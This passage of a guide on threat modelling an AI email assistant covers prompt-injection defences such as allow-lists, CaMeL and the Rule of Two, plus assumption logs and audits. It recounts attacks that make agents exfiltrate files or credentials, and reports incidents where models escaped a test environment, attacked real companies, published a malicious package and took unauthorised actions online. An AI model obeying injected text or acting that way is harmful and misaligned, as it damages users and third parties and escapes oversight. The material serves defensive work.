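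Claude Code used to ask permission before most commands. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour was being studied. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

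The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through, or about 5%. So the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot. The email team had at first left this dependence out of its calculation. If the assistant's users approved 95% of dangerous requests, the estimate for T-07 would change only from 1 in 26 to 1 in 25.

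Anthropic responded by making the classifier, instead of the user, the default reviewer for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and had earlier said the classifier was arguably a step backwards for users who do check every action carefully.

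The experiment is limited evidence about email. The testers were approving coding commands in an artificial project where they had little to lose, and people might check a message sent under their own name more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But refusals fell over a session, as one would expect from fatigue, and an email assistant that asks about every message would cause a lot of fatigue.

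Users do seem to engage with some requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. People may reject a plan because it is unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the figures are not directly comparable. The difference is still some evidence that the email assistant should ask rarely and about decisions users can judge. "Send 'Salaries 2026' to an address you have never written to?" is a better question than a general request to approve the next step.

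The threat model's entry for user approval should now say that the person clicking will probably approve a convincing attack.

### How Chromium moved its boundary

The Chromium developers faced a similar choice after Spectre disproved their assumption that the browser could keep websites' data apart inside a single process (a running program with its own area of memory).

The interim measures could not restore that assumption. Chromium's developers call the changes to compiled web code "only a mitigation", because it is very likely impossible to find every pattern that Spectre exploits. Making clocks less precise also has limits, since a browser contains many clocks and useful websites need some of them. The developers considered asking users for permission before running risky functions, but worried about warning fatigue and the difficulty of explaining the danger accurately.

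Chromium's developers therefore made Site Isolation the main defence. It puts different websites into different processes, which moves the security boundary from checks inside a process to the process itself. The browser relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart, and Chromium's document explicitly places attacks across that boundary outside its threat model.

Chromium's developers estimated that the new boundary would raise memory use by about 10%, and by more on many Android phones, where the increase could be prohibitive. Desktop users got the protection first, and by July 2018 Chrome 67 had it switched on for 99% of them. With the protection in place, Google planned to bring back the precise timers it had restricted as an interim measure, a restriction that had made the browser less useful.

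Site Isolation also had known gaps. It separates sites, but one site can include several web addresses run by different people. Some kinds of file could still end up in the wrong process. Academics later used an attack called Spook.js to recover data from Chrome despite the protection, according to The Record's *New CPU side-channel attack takes aim at Chrome's Site Isolation feature*. So the replacement boundary needed its own entry in the threat model and its own tests.

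The email team can make the same change. Its old threat model relied on hidden instructions not reaching the assistant. The team could instead assume that a stranger's email may control everything the assistant writes and every action it requests, and then decide which of those actions ordinary software should refuse.

### Deterministic controls for AI agents

Microsoft (2025) described its defences a month after EchoLeak became public. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if the model misbehaves. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically. It therefore designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed, and tries to prevent them from doing harm. For example, after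 an outside researcher showed that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that method and looked for variants of it.

The AI red team at the chip company NVIDIA reached a similar view from testing. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, reports on six months of assessments. When an agent proved exploitable, the team usually found the same failures:

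- People who should not have had access to the agent could use it.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted the agent's outgoing network connections.
- Passwords and access keys were readable by the agent.

NVIDIA recommends fixing such weaknesses with controls outside the model's reach, such as a short list of servers that the agent may contact. Its testers found that these network limits slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. But in some cases, when the testers could not send credentials over the network, they persuaded the agent to print them in the chat.

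The post also warns about fixed rules that are too permissive. A list of permitted commands may include one that installs software or runs a project's tests, and an attacker who controls the project's files can use either to run their own code. The post doesn't report how many agents were tested or how often each failure occurred, so it is good evidence that these failures recur but not of how common they are.

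### The Rule of Two and removing a capability

Meta offers a quick way to find designs that need such controls. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

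The email assistant has all three. Meta gives three ways to change a nearly identical assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, it could lose access to private data, or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The assistant's original design already asked users to approve each message, so it nominally satisfied the rule before the red-team test. Meta acknowledges this weakness, citing a user who blindly confirms a warning as an example of how a compliant design can fail, and says the rule supplements other security principles rather than replacing them. After Anthropic's experiment, a team would be unwise to treat a user's approval click and a list of trusted recipients as equally strong ways to meet the rule.

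Removing a capability altogether is the simplest alternative to relying on a weak defence. If an assistant cannot send mail, no injected instruction can make it do so, and the team has one less defence to maintain. But the assistant could then only read mail, and users who wanted it to reply might paste private text into a different product that the team does not control.

A team can often remove a capability for only part of the time. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and loses its ability to communicate when it moves on to internal systems. Similarly, once the email assistant has read a stranger's email, software could switch off its access to the file store for the rest of the session. Users could still search their files in a new session, but they could no longer ask the assistant to use the company's documents to answer a new customer's email, which may be the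 most useful thing it does.

### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, a design published by Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues in 2025, tries to keep all three properties by controlling how they combine. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a division of work between two language models. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send Priya a summary of this week's complaints. A privileged model receives this request but none of the mail, and writes a short program that fetches the complaints, has them summarised and sends the result to Priya. A quarantined model reads the complaints and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Hidden instructions in a complaint cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without access to the mail.

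The hidden instructions can still distort the summary, and they may supply a false address if the program has to look up Priya's in an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) stresses that separating the plan from the data does not by itself protect the data. CaMeL addresses this with security policies. Software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against the policies before every action. A policy might, for example, forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

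Papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and injections, with comparable task performance. Other researchers who reran it found a large loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the researchers' own system completed 59.

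*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with four recent models on 21 AgentDojo tasks that involve the messaging service Slack. Together, the models completed 20 of 84 tasks with the security policies on and 61 with them off. The policies therefore caused most of the loss in completed tasks in this test, and the separation of plan and data caused much less.

This may also explain why Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version of CaMeL tended to reduce task completion less as models improved, and only modestly for the strongest models. Better models seem to be good at writing a plan without seeing the data. They ran CaMeL without security policies, which can block a task however good the model is.

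Any improvement from switching the policies off comes with weaker security. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL on one model, and that with them every attack failed. It also identifies a kind of task that the separation cannot protect. If the user says "read this file and follow its instructions", the file's author is supposed to control what happens. The email assistant would have the same problem with "do whatever Maria's email asks".

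The guarantee can also fail when teams connect several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL, in which one read a database, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinating agent included a database summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging agent email private data to an outsider. The researchers prevented this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent and never with the separate channels. A team that looked only at the 0.2% might not have noticed that the guarantee had failed.

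These studies do not show that strict control always makes an agent less useful. In *Environment Steering* (2026), rules on how data may flow cut attack success on AgentDojo by 23.7% on average across five models and raised task success by 12.7%. The exception was a model that already did nearly everything right, because the rules blocked some of its safe actions. *APPA* (2026) tested an agent that receives suggestions for a permitted way to finish its task when a rule stops it. Without those suggestions, the agent completed only 35.0% of one set of office tasks, although no attack succeeded with or without them. Both papers test their developers' own systems, as most of this research does, and the developers of a rival system may not have found the best settings for CaMeL.

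For the email team, CaMeL would require a major redesign that would take an uncertain amount of effort. A simple rule limiting who can receive mail gives part of the same protection and is much easier to check.

### How much credit model-level defences deserve

People who secure AI agents disagree about defences that depend on a model's judgement, such as training, standing instructions and classifiers. NVIDIA's red team puts little trust in them. Its testers often defeated such defences just by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system, and the team recommends deterministic controls as the first line of defence. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says "Instructions alone are a weak defense". The argument for this view is that an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues support it, as do the results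 of Ghosh and colleagues, whose repaired assistant still failed against every threat at least once.

However, there is evidence that these defences make successful attacks much rarer. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 720 injection attempts against each of several models. With no added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access, and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. *APPA* leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation partly because leading models now resist all of AgentDojo's ready-made injections without help. An attacker who fails 999 times in 1,000 needs more time and is more likely to be discovered. Even NVIDIA's testers report that working around refusals and output filters slowed them down.

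This evidence is weaker than it looks for a threat model like the email assistant's. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older Anthropic model and did not revise them for the models in the test. AgentDojo's injections are also static. The results are valuable because they show that careless or mass-produced attacks now often fail against the best models, but they are much less informative about attackers who study one product for a week.

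The two sides also disagree less in practice than their recommendations suggest. Microsoft uses both kinds of defence, and Meta recommends several layers as well as its rule. They still differ mostly on what a team can leave out when attacks rarely succeed. If a harm is small and easy to reverse, making it less frequent may be enough. But the design should not depend on a model refusing every time when the harm is severe and permanent, such as the theft of a company's files. The email team can therefore count the classifier when it estimates how often attacks will succeed, but should no longer use it to exclude T-07.

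Deterministic controls need similar care. Two of the three safeguards that EchoLeak defeated were fixed rules, one about links and one about permitted addresses. Software enforced both exactly as written, but neither covered what the attackers did. A team can rely on a deterministic control only for the specific action it blocks, and only on the routes where somebody has checked it.

### What companies have adopted

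The public evidence on adoption is patchy. Large suppliers now commonly combine model-level defences with fixed limits. Microsoft says it restricts how data can leave through Copilot's output, and in Outlook users have to send Copilot's drafts themselves. Google's assistant asks users to confirm certain risky actions. Meta and OpenAI publish similar guidance, but that is not evidence of how many of their customers follow it. The research on CaMeL described above consists of benchmark tests, which do not measure its use in commercial products.

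Smaller deployments seem to lag behind. NVIDIA's testers repeatedly found agents with no limits on network access, and many users weaken the limits they have. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks off, and that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules approving shell commands in advance. Many of those rules were so broad that they allowed nearly anything. A threat model should therefore list, for each control, whether users can turn it off and how many do.

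### A list of permitted recipients

The email team decides to replace its temporary ban with a list of permitted recipients. The list contains colleagues and the outside contacts each user has added. The mail server, which is ordinary software outside the model, rejects any message from the assistant to anyone not on the list. This protects against the most direct version of T-07, however persuasive the stranger's email is.

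The assistant must not be able to edit the list of permitted recipients, or an injected instruction could make it add the attacker before sending the files. The team also should not add people automatically when a user replies to them, because an attacker could get onto the list by asking an innocent question. The check has to cover copied recipients, forwarding rules and calendar invitations. It also has to cover group addresses, since a permitted mailing list may have members outside the company.

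Suppose that 8% of the messages users ask the assistant to send are for people not on the list. Rejecting these messages outright would annoy users and push them to add contacts carelessly. Instead, the assistant prepares a draft with an empty recipient field, and the user fills in the address and sends it from the normal mail program. If the assistant filled in the address, the protection would again depend on the user noticing a wrong one.

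The list leaves several dangers in place:

- A permitted recipient may be an attacker, or an attacker may have taken over their account.
- The assistant may send a confidential file to a colleague who should not see it.
- An injected instruction may make the assistant send phishing links to colleagues in the user's name.
- Data may leave without any email being sent. EchoLeak worked this way, through an image that the user's software loaded automatically.
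- The assistant may still give the user a false account of another message, which is threat T-11.

The team therefore narrows T-07 to what the list actually prevents, and gives the remaining dangers their own entries.

| Entry | New wording |
|---|---|
| Starting assumption | A stranger's email may control what the assistant writes and which actions it requests |
| Classifier (A-01) | Misses about 7% of adaptive attempts. Counted in estimates of frequency; excludes no threat |
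| Recipient check (A-09, new) | The mail server rejects every message from the assistant to an unlisted address, and the assistant cannot change the list. Checked on all sending routes |
| Files emailed to an unlisted address (T-07) | Prevented while A-09 holds. Reopen if the assistant gains another way to send mail |
| Files or phishing links sent to a permitted recipient (T-12, new) | Open. Reduced by the classifier, trained resistance and user approval |
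| Data leaves through images, links or file sharing (T-13, new) | Open. The team will block outside images and stop the assistant from changing sharing settings |
| False reports of messages (T-11) | Accepted by the security lead until 30 June 2027. The assistant shows the original message beside each summary |

### Accepting what remains

Some risk will remain after any of these choices, and the team should describe it in terms of harm. OpenAI's guide uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that is still possible with the enforced controls in place. It also suggests asking what is the most serious thing an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Before the change, the email assistant could send any file the user could read to anyone in the world, and only a tired user could stop it. Afterwards, it can send those files only to people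 on the list.

OpenAI adds that approving or blocking an outgoing message does not undo any earlier reading of sensitive data. The assistant can still search the whole file store, so any outgoing channel the team has overlooked exposes every file in it. Limiting each search to the folders relevant to the user's request would reduce the harm from both T-12 and T-13, though some searches would miss results.

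Accepting T-11 is reasonable. A false summary can mislead a user, but the original message appears beside it, and preventing the threat completely would mean not summarising strangers' mail. Accepting T-07 at 1 in 26 would be much harder to justify, because stolen files cannot be recovered and an attacker can send more than one email. If the company accepted it anyway, the people whose files were at risk should know, since they would bear most of the harm.

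## Keeping the history of assumptions and checking that revisions are carried through

The email assistant's threat model now assumes that the classifier misses about 7% of adaptive attempts and that the mail server rejects messages to unlisted addresses. Either statement could become false within months, for example if the developers replace the classifier or an administrator changes the mail server's settings. Someone will then need to know what the team believed before, why it changed its mind, and whether the judgements that relied on the old belief changed too. A dated log for each assumption makes this possible. (All dates and figures for the email assistant are illustrative.)

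### The states of an assumption

A log is easier to check if every assumption has one of a few named states and the team has agreed what evidence changes an assumption's state. Six states are enough for the email assistant.

| State | Meaning | What permits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The evidence is still weaker than the record requires | A written claim with an owner |
| Supported | The evidence has reached the required strength for the system in use | A test or check of the required kind |
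| In doubt | Something has happened that could make the claim false | A review trigger, or a bad result that nobody has checked yet |
| Refuted | The claim is false | The refuting result named in the record, once the team has ruled out errors in the test |
| Reinstated | The same claim holds again after a fix | New evidence of the required strength, gathered after the fix |
| Retired | Nothing relies on the claim any more | A search showing that no threat or design decision depends on it |

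Under these rules, the original claim about the classifier (A-01) never moved past the "proposed" status. If only supported or reinstated assumptions could exclude a threat, the team would have had to keep the threat of stolen files (T-07) open.

Lowering an assumption's state should be easier than raising it. Anyone on the team can mark an assumption as in doubt without proof, but only the owner can remove the doubt, and only with evidence. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose similar rules for AI agents at financial institutions. Their software compares each agent's reasoning with examples that validators have approved. A small departure puts the agent "under review" while the agents that depend on it keep running. A large departure, or a review that misses its deadline, quarantines the agent and blocks everything downstream. The deadline is two days for the riskiest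 agents and 14 days for the least risky. A quarantined agent must pass its full set of tests before it returns.

The deadline is worth copying, because without one a team can leave an assumption in doubt indefinitely and never admit that the assumption has failed. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their scheme only in a simulation with 17 agents and artificial data. When they made one agent fail, the software blocked exactly the six that depended on it. The test shows that the rules work as designed, but it doesn't show that a bank could keep such an inventory accurate.

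Refuted and retired assumptions also need separate labels. If the team replaces its classifier, it can retire the claims about the old one. But a claim that a test refuted should stay marked as refuted, because the next classifier from the same supplier may have the same weakness.

### The classifier's log

The log numbers each version of a claim, so that rewording a refuted claim cannot pass for reinstating it.

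| Date | What happened | Claim and state |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2026 | Classifier 1.2 missed none of 300 static attacks | Version 1, "misses at most 1%": proposed |
| 27 November 2026 | Tester's log listed 16 misses in 200 adaptive messages | Version 1: in doubt |
| 2 December 2026 | Team checked the scoring and confirmed 14 misses, six of them in the first 100 messages | Version 1: refuted. Version 2, "misses about 7%": supported |
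| 4 December 2026 | Security lead signed the revised threat model | No change |
| 1 February 2027 | Developers installed classifier 1.3 | Version 2: in doubt |
| 3 February 2027 | Classifier 1.3 blocked all 14 of the earlier successful messages | Version 2: still in doubt |
| 26 February 2027 | A new tester got 8 of 200 new adaptive messages past classifier 1.3 | Version 2: retired. Version 3, "misses about 4%": supported |

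The developers had built classifier 1.3 with those 14 messages in mind, so only a new adaptive test, not the 3 February result, could remove the doubt.

The log should give the new miss rate of 4% from 26 February without claiming that version 1.3 is better, even though the earlier rate was 7%. Two of the original 14 misses were the mail software's fault, which the developers had since fixed, so the fair comparison is between 12 misses and 8. That difference could be due to chance, because two classifiers that both missed 5% of messages would differ by at least four misses in 200 about 40% of the time. The interval for the new rate is about 2% to 8%, so the original claim of at most 1% is still false.

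A separate assumption (A-02), that the classifier receives the same text as the assistant, is an example of reinstatement. The two messages that the mail software shortened had refuted it. After the software was fixed, the team sent 60 long messages in different formats and compared the text that reached each component. Every pair matched, so the team reinstated A-02 with its wording unchanged.

### Why old entries stay

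If a customer discovers in March 2027 that files leaked the previous October, the team has to establish what it believed and which limits were in force at the time. If it had overwritten A-01 at each revision, it would have only the February figure. An assumption log needs the same protections that Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend for records of what agents do: people can add to the log but cannot alter it unnoticed, and risk staff can read it without going through the business team.

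Published reviews can work the same way. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, kept both its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what METR thought before the report changed.

Where possible, entries should record both when something became true and when the team learned of it. These dates can be far apart. According to a security blog's post on Anthropic's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively worsened its rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. A log with only the date of discovery would make it look as if the classifier had worked until then. With both dates, a team can list the decisions it made during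 the gap and reopen those that relied on the classifier.

### Calendar reviews and event triggers

A team can review its assumptions at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this question for models of catastrophic AI risks. They did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt updates, rather than a fixed calendar alone. Plausible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, new evaluation results and the failure of a core assumption. Fixed intervals alone may be too slow when things change quickly and may waste work when little has changed.

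This is expert opinion about a different kind of risk model, and the workshop did not compare the two approaches in practice. But the reasoning applies to the email assistant. If the team reviewed A-01 every January and July, a new classifier installed in February could run for five months before the team reviewed the old rating.

Event triggers work only if somebody notices the event. Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring depends partly on who can see the relevant information and who has the authority and resources to act on it. A supplier may change something without telling its customers, so the email team still needs the six-month limit in A-01's record. Narayanan and Nagaraj's software similarly looks for new or altered agents both on a regular schedule and whenever someone changes a configuration file.

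Lists of triggers for updating threat models of conventional software cover much of what a team needs. SAFECode's *Tactical Threat Modeling* (2017), a guide from an industry non-profit, recommends considering an update after changes to data handling, security controls or the channels between components, and after adding any component, even one that seems minor and unrelated to security. If a review confirms that the threat model is still correct, that result also deserves a dated entry.

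Most of SAFECode's triggers are changes the team makes itself. An AI application can also change because of something its provider does, or because someone edits a paragraph of plain English.

| Event | Assumption it puts in doubt | How the team can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The model resists injected instructions as often as it did in testing | Compare the version named in each response with the version tested |
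| Someone edits the assistant's standing instructions | The same assumption, and any other that the team tested with the old wording | Compare a fingerprint of the text in use with that of the approved text |
| The assistant gains a tool, such as calendar access | The recipient check covers every way of sending data | Require a threat model review before anyone switches the tool on |
| New documents enter the assistant's search index | The document scanner stops hidden instructions in files | Log where documents come from and who can edit them |
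| Researchers publish a new attack | The classifier's measured miss rate | Make one person responsible for trying relevant attacks within a set time |

The search index is easy to forget because adding documents does not feel like changing the system. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list index updates and drifting settings among the changes that can alter an application's behaviour after release. They recommend logging the source, freshness and fingerprint of the documents an application retrieves, so investigators can find unexpected edits.

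Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest running such checks more often for riskier agents. For the riskiest, software would compare the standing instructions with the approved version every time the agent runs, and check the model version with the provider every hour. Weekly checks would be enough for the least risky. When the provider changes the model, Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent until it passes its tests again, with no exceptions for the two riskier tiers.

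Suspension might leave the email assistant's customers without the product and with no warning. The team could instead pay for access to a fixed model version and test each new version before switching. If the provider does not offer fixed versions, the team should rely little on the model's trained resistance and depend on controls that work the same way whatever the model does.

Triggers can also be too sensitive. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a common way of setting the alarm threshold flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents that were behaving normally. People who receive that many false alarms will soon stop reading them. If a trigger has fired twenty times without changing a rating, the team should probably make it more specific.

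### An isolated test environment that was online

One wrong setting can make some assumptions false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes such a case. The company had been testing whether its Claude models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some of the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about it.

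In four runs of one test, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. A third model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

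Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review and halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified all three incidents. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected the activity.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the original search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The assumption that the tests were offline had therefore been false in at least one run about six months before anyone noticed.

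This assumption was unusually well recorded, because it appeared in the instructions for every affected run, but nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a simple version of this check, software inside the test environment would try to contact an outside server and stop the test if it got a reply. The software would have to repeat the check during each run, because each one involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work and a setting can change in that time.

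The check should also be independent of the system under test. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. Checking whether a network connection succeeds avoids this problem, since the result doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It set out its earlier view, said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements, and described the new evidence. A good log entry for a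 refuted assumption would contain the same three elements.

A continuous check covers only the assumption it tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Claude took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a check for accidental connections would have found nothing wrong. The assumption that failed was about the model's behaviour.

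The email assistant's recipient check (A-09) similarly depends on settings. Every night, the team can have a test account try to send a harmless message to an unlisted address by every route the assistant can use. If a message arrives, A-09 is refuted, and the team reopens T-07 that morning rather than at the next scheduled review.

### What organisations do

The best evidence on everyday practice comes from Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. They interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that threat models need periodic reassessment, but teams mostly did threat modelling once and seldom revisited the results.

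Follow-up usually depended on the development team and its product owner, although security staff pursued some severe problems themselves. None of the organisations had software that started a reassessment when a change might have introduced new threats. Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, often found problems that teams already knew about but had not fixed.

Some participants avoided stricter rules because they feared that mandatory threat modelling would become a box-ticking exercise, and one expected it to make people stop writing things down. Another worried about a tool opening ten thousand tickets automatically. These objections support keeping full logs only for assumptions that the threat model's conclusions depend on, and having software record routine facts such as version numbers.

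The study is small and covers large Dutch organisations in critical sectors, with contacts supplied by the government agency that sponsored the research. These organisations may be more careful than most. The interviews took place before AI agents were common, so they cannot show how teams handle changes to models or prompts. They do suggest that a team should not expect reassessment to happen just because everyone agrees it should.

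### What official texts require

Some organisations have a legal or contractual duty to keep parts of this history. Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control that requires a plan of action and milestones. The plan lists the weaknesses found in assessments and the planned repairs, and the organisation must update it as audits, assessments and monitoring produce new findings. The catalogue applies to most US federal information systems, including many run by contractors, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily.

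A plan of action tracks repairs but not the team's assumptions, which are kept in the assumption log. The email team could complete every repair in its plan and still have a threat ranked low because the ranking relies on a defence that failed. The team should therefore link each item in the plan to the assumptions affected by the weakness that the item addresses.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to maintain a risk management process throughout the system's life, and to review and update it regularly. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary email assistant would probably not be high-risk, but a version that ranks job applicants by their emails could be.

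The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter is for companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think that their case for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. For their most capable models, they also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to include a log of changes. The code is less specific about methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that it calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

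This part of the code would not normally cover a company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model. The company could still ask its provider for the log of changes, which may reveal a trigger it would otherwise miss.

### Two probes for auditors

An auditor needs to know whether the log matches what people do. Dykstra (2026) proposes two measures in *Accountable partial understanding*. Evidence linkage is whether someone can trace each claim behind an action to evidence they can inspect, to explicit assumptions and to a responsible person. Invalidation latency is how long it takes to recognise that earlier evidence no longer applies.

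To check that decisions are linked to evidence, the auditor can pick 20 threats the team excluded or ranked low and ask why. Suppose the team has a recorded assumption for 14 of them, nine of those assumptions link to a test report the auditor can open, and six of those reports cover the version now in use. The team then has current evidence for only 30% of these decisions, even though 70% have an assumption on file.

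The auditor should also work in the other direction, from a test result to the changes it led to. The adaptive test of the classifier should lead them to T-07, the false reports of messages (T-11) and the scanner for shared documents. A team that corrected only T-07 would fail this check.

To measure invalidation latency, the auditor introduces a change and times the organisation's response. Dykstra suggests software updates, altered settings, new tool permissions, missing monitoring data and edited prompts. The auditor then checks whether the organisation identifies the affected claims and evidence, restricts what the system may do if necessary, and updates its list of unknowns.

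For example, an auditor edits the standing instructions in a test copy of the email assistant at nine on a Monday morning. Software reports the mismatch two minutes later, and on Wednesday the owner marks the model's trained resistance as in doubt. By the following Monday, nobody has looked at the threats that depend on that resistance, and the threat model has been out of date for a week. A single latency figure would not show which step was slow, so the auditor should time each step separately.

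Withholding data is a particularly good way to test whether anyone is monitoring the results, because an automatic check that has stopped running can easily look like one that has found no problems. The auditor can switch off the nightly test of the recipient check and see how long it takes anyone to ask why no results are arriving.

Dykstra has not tested these probes on real organisations and leaves their measurement as an open question. A team may also respond quickly to planted changes because it knows which kinds auditors tend to plant, so good results are only weak evidence about unexpected failures. Real incidents help to fill this gap. Anthropic's six months, for example, is the measured latency for a failure that nobody had planned.

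Whoever operates a defence should not control all the evidence about it. Dykstra is especially concerned about AI agents that write a change, generate the tests for it and then certify the results. A second model helps little if it has the same instructions, tools and data. For the email assistant, the auditor could ask who can edit the classifier, the test results and the log. If one person or agent can edit all three, the log is mostly that party's own account of its work.

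### Agreement on different grounds

An outside reviewer can accept a team's conclusion while rejecting much of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic rated this risk as low, arguing in part that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that misalignment could cause.

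Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

A log that recorded only "METR agrees: low" would omit METR's reason for agreeing, which is the most useful part of the review. That reason weakens whenever Anthropic builds a more capable model, even if every safeguard stays the same, so anyone relying on METR's agreement should treat a large increase in capability as a review trigger. Anthropic's fuller argument also requires watching for safeguard failures and new evidence of misalignment.

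The review is limited as evidence because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact the text, although the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much more non-public information and also ended in partial agreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

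The email team may face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose it tells an outside reviewer that file theft is unlikely because of both the classifier and the recipient check. The reviewer agrees that theft is unlikely, but only because of the recipient check. The team should record that reason in the log, because if it later relaxes the recipient check, it can no longer cite the reviewer's agreement.

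### Signs of evasion

Teams sometimes record a failure and then avoid its consequences. An auditor can look for these signs:

- Someone closed the ticket for a failed defence, but the defence's rating did not change.
- The claim became narrower after the test, so that the successful attacks no longer count against it.
- The team changed the refuting result after seeing the test result.
- A rating rose, and the only new evidence is that the old attacks have stopped working.
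- An assumption has been in doubt for months and still excludes a threat.
- The team retired an assumption soon after a bad result without ever marking it as refuted.
- An interim limit has had several new end dates, but nobody is working on a replacement.
- The evidence is older than the version of the system that it supposedly supports.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, a team may narrow a claim because the original wording was careless, as long as it gives the excluded attacks their own entry. If a ticket was closed without a change to the rating, an auditor should accept that only if a retest showed that the repair had restored the original claim, or if the problem never affected that claim and somebody recorded why. The developers' belief that they fixed the problem is not enough, because the email team's developers also believed that their first adjustments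 to the classifier had worked.

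## Choosing what to test next

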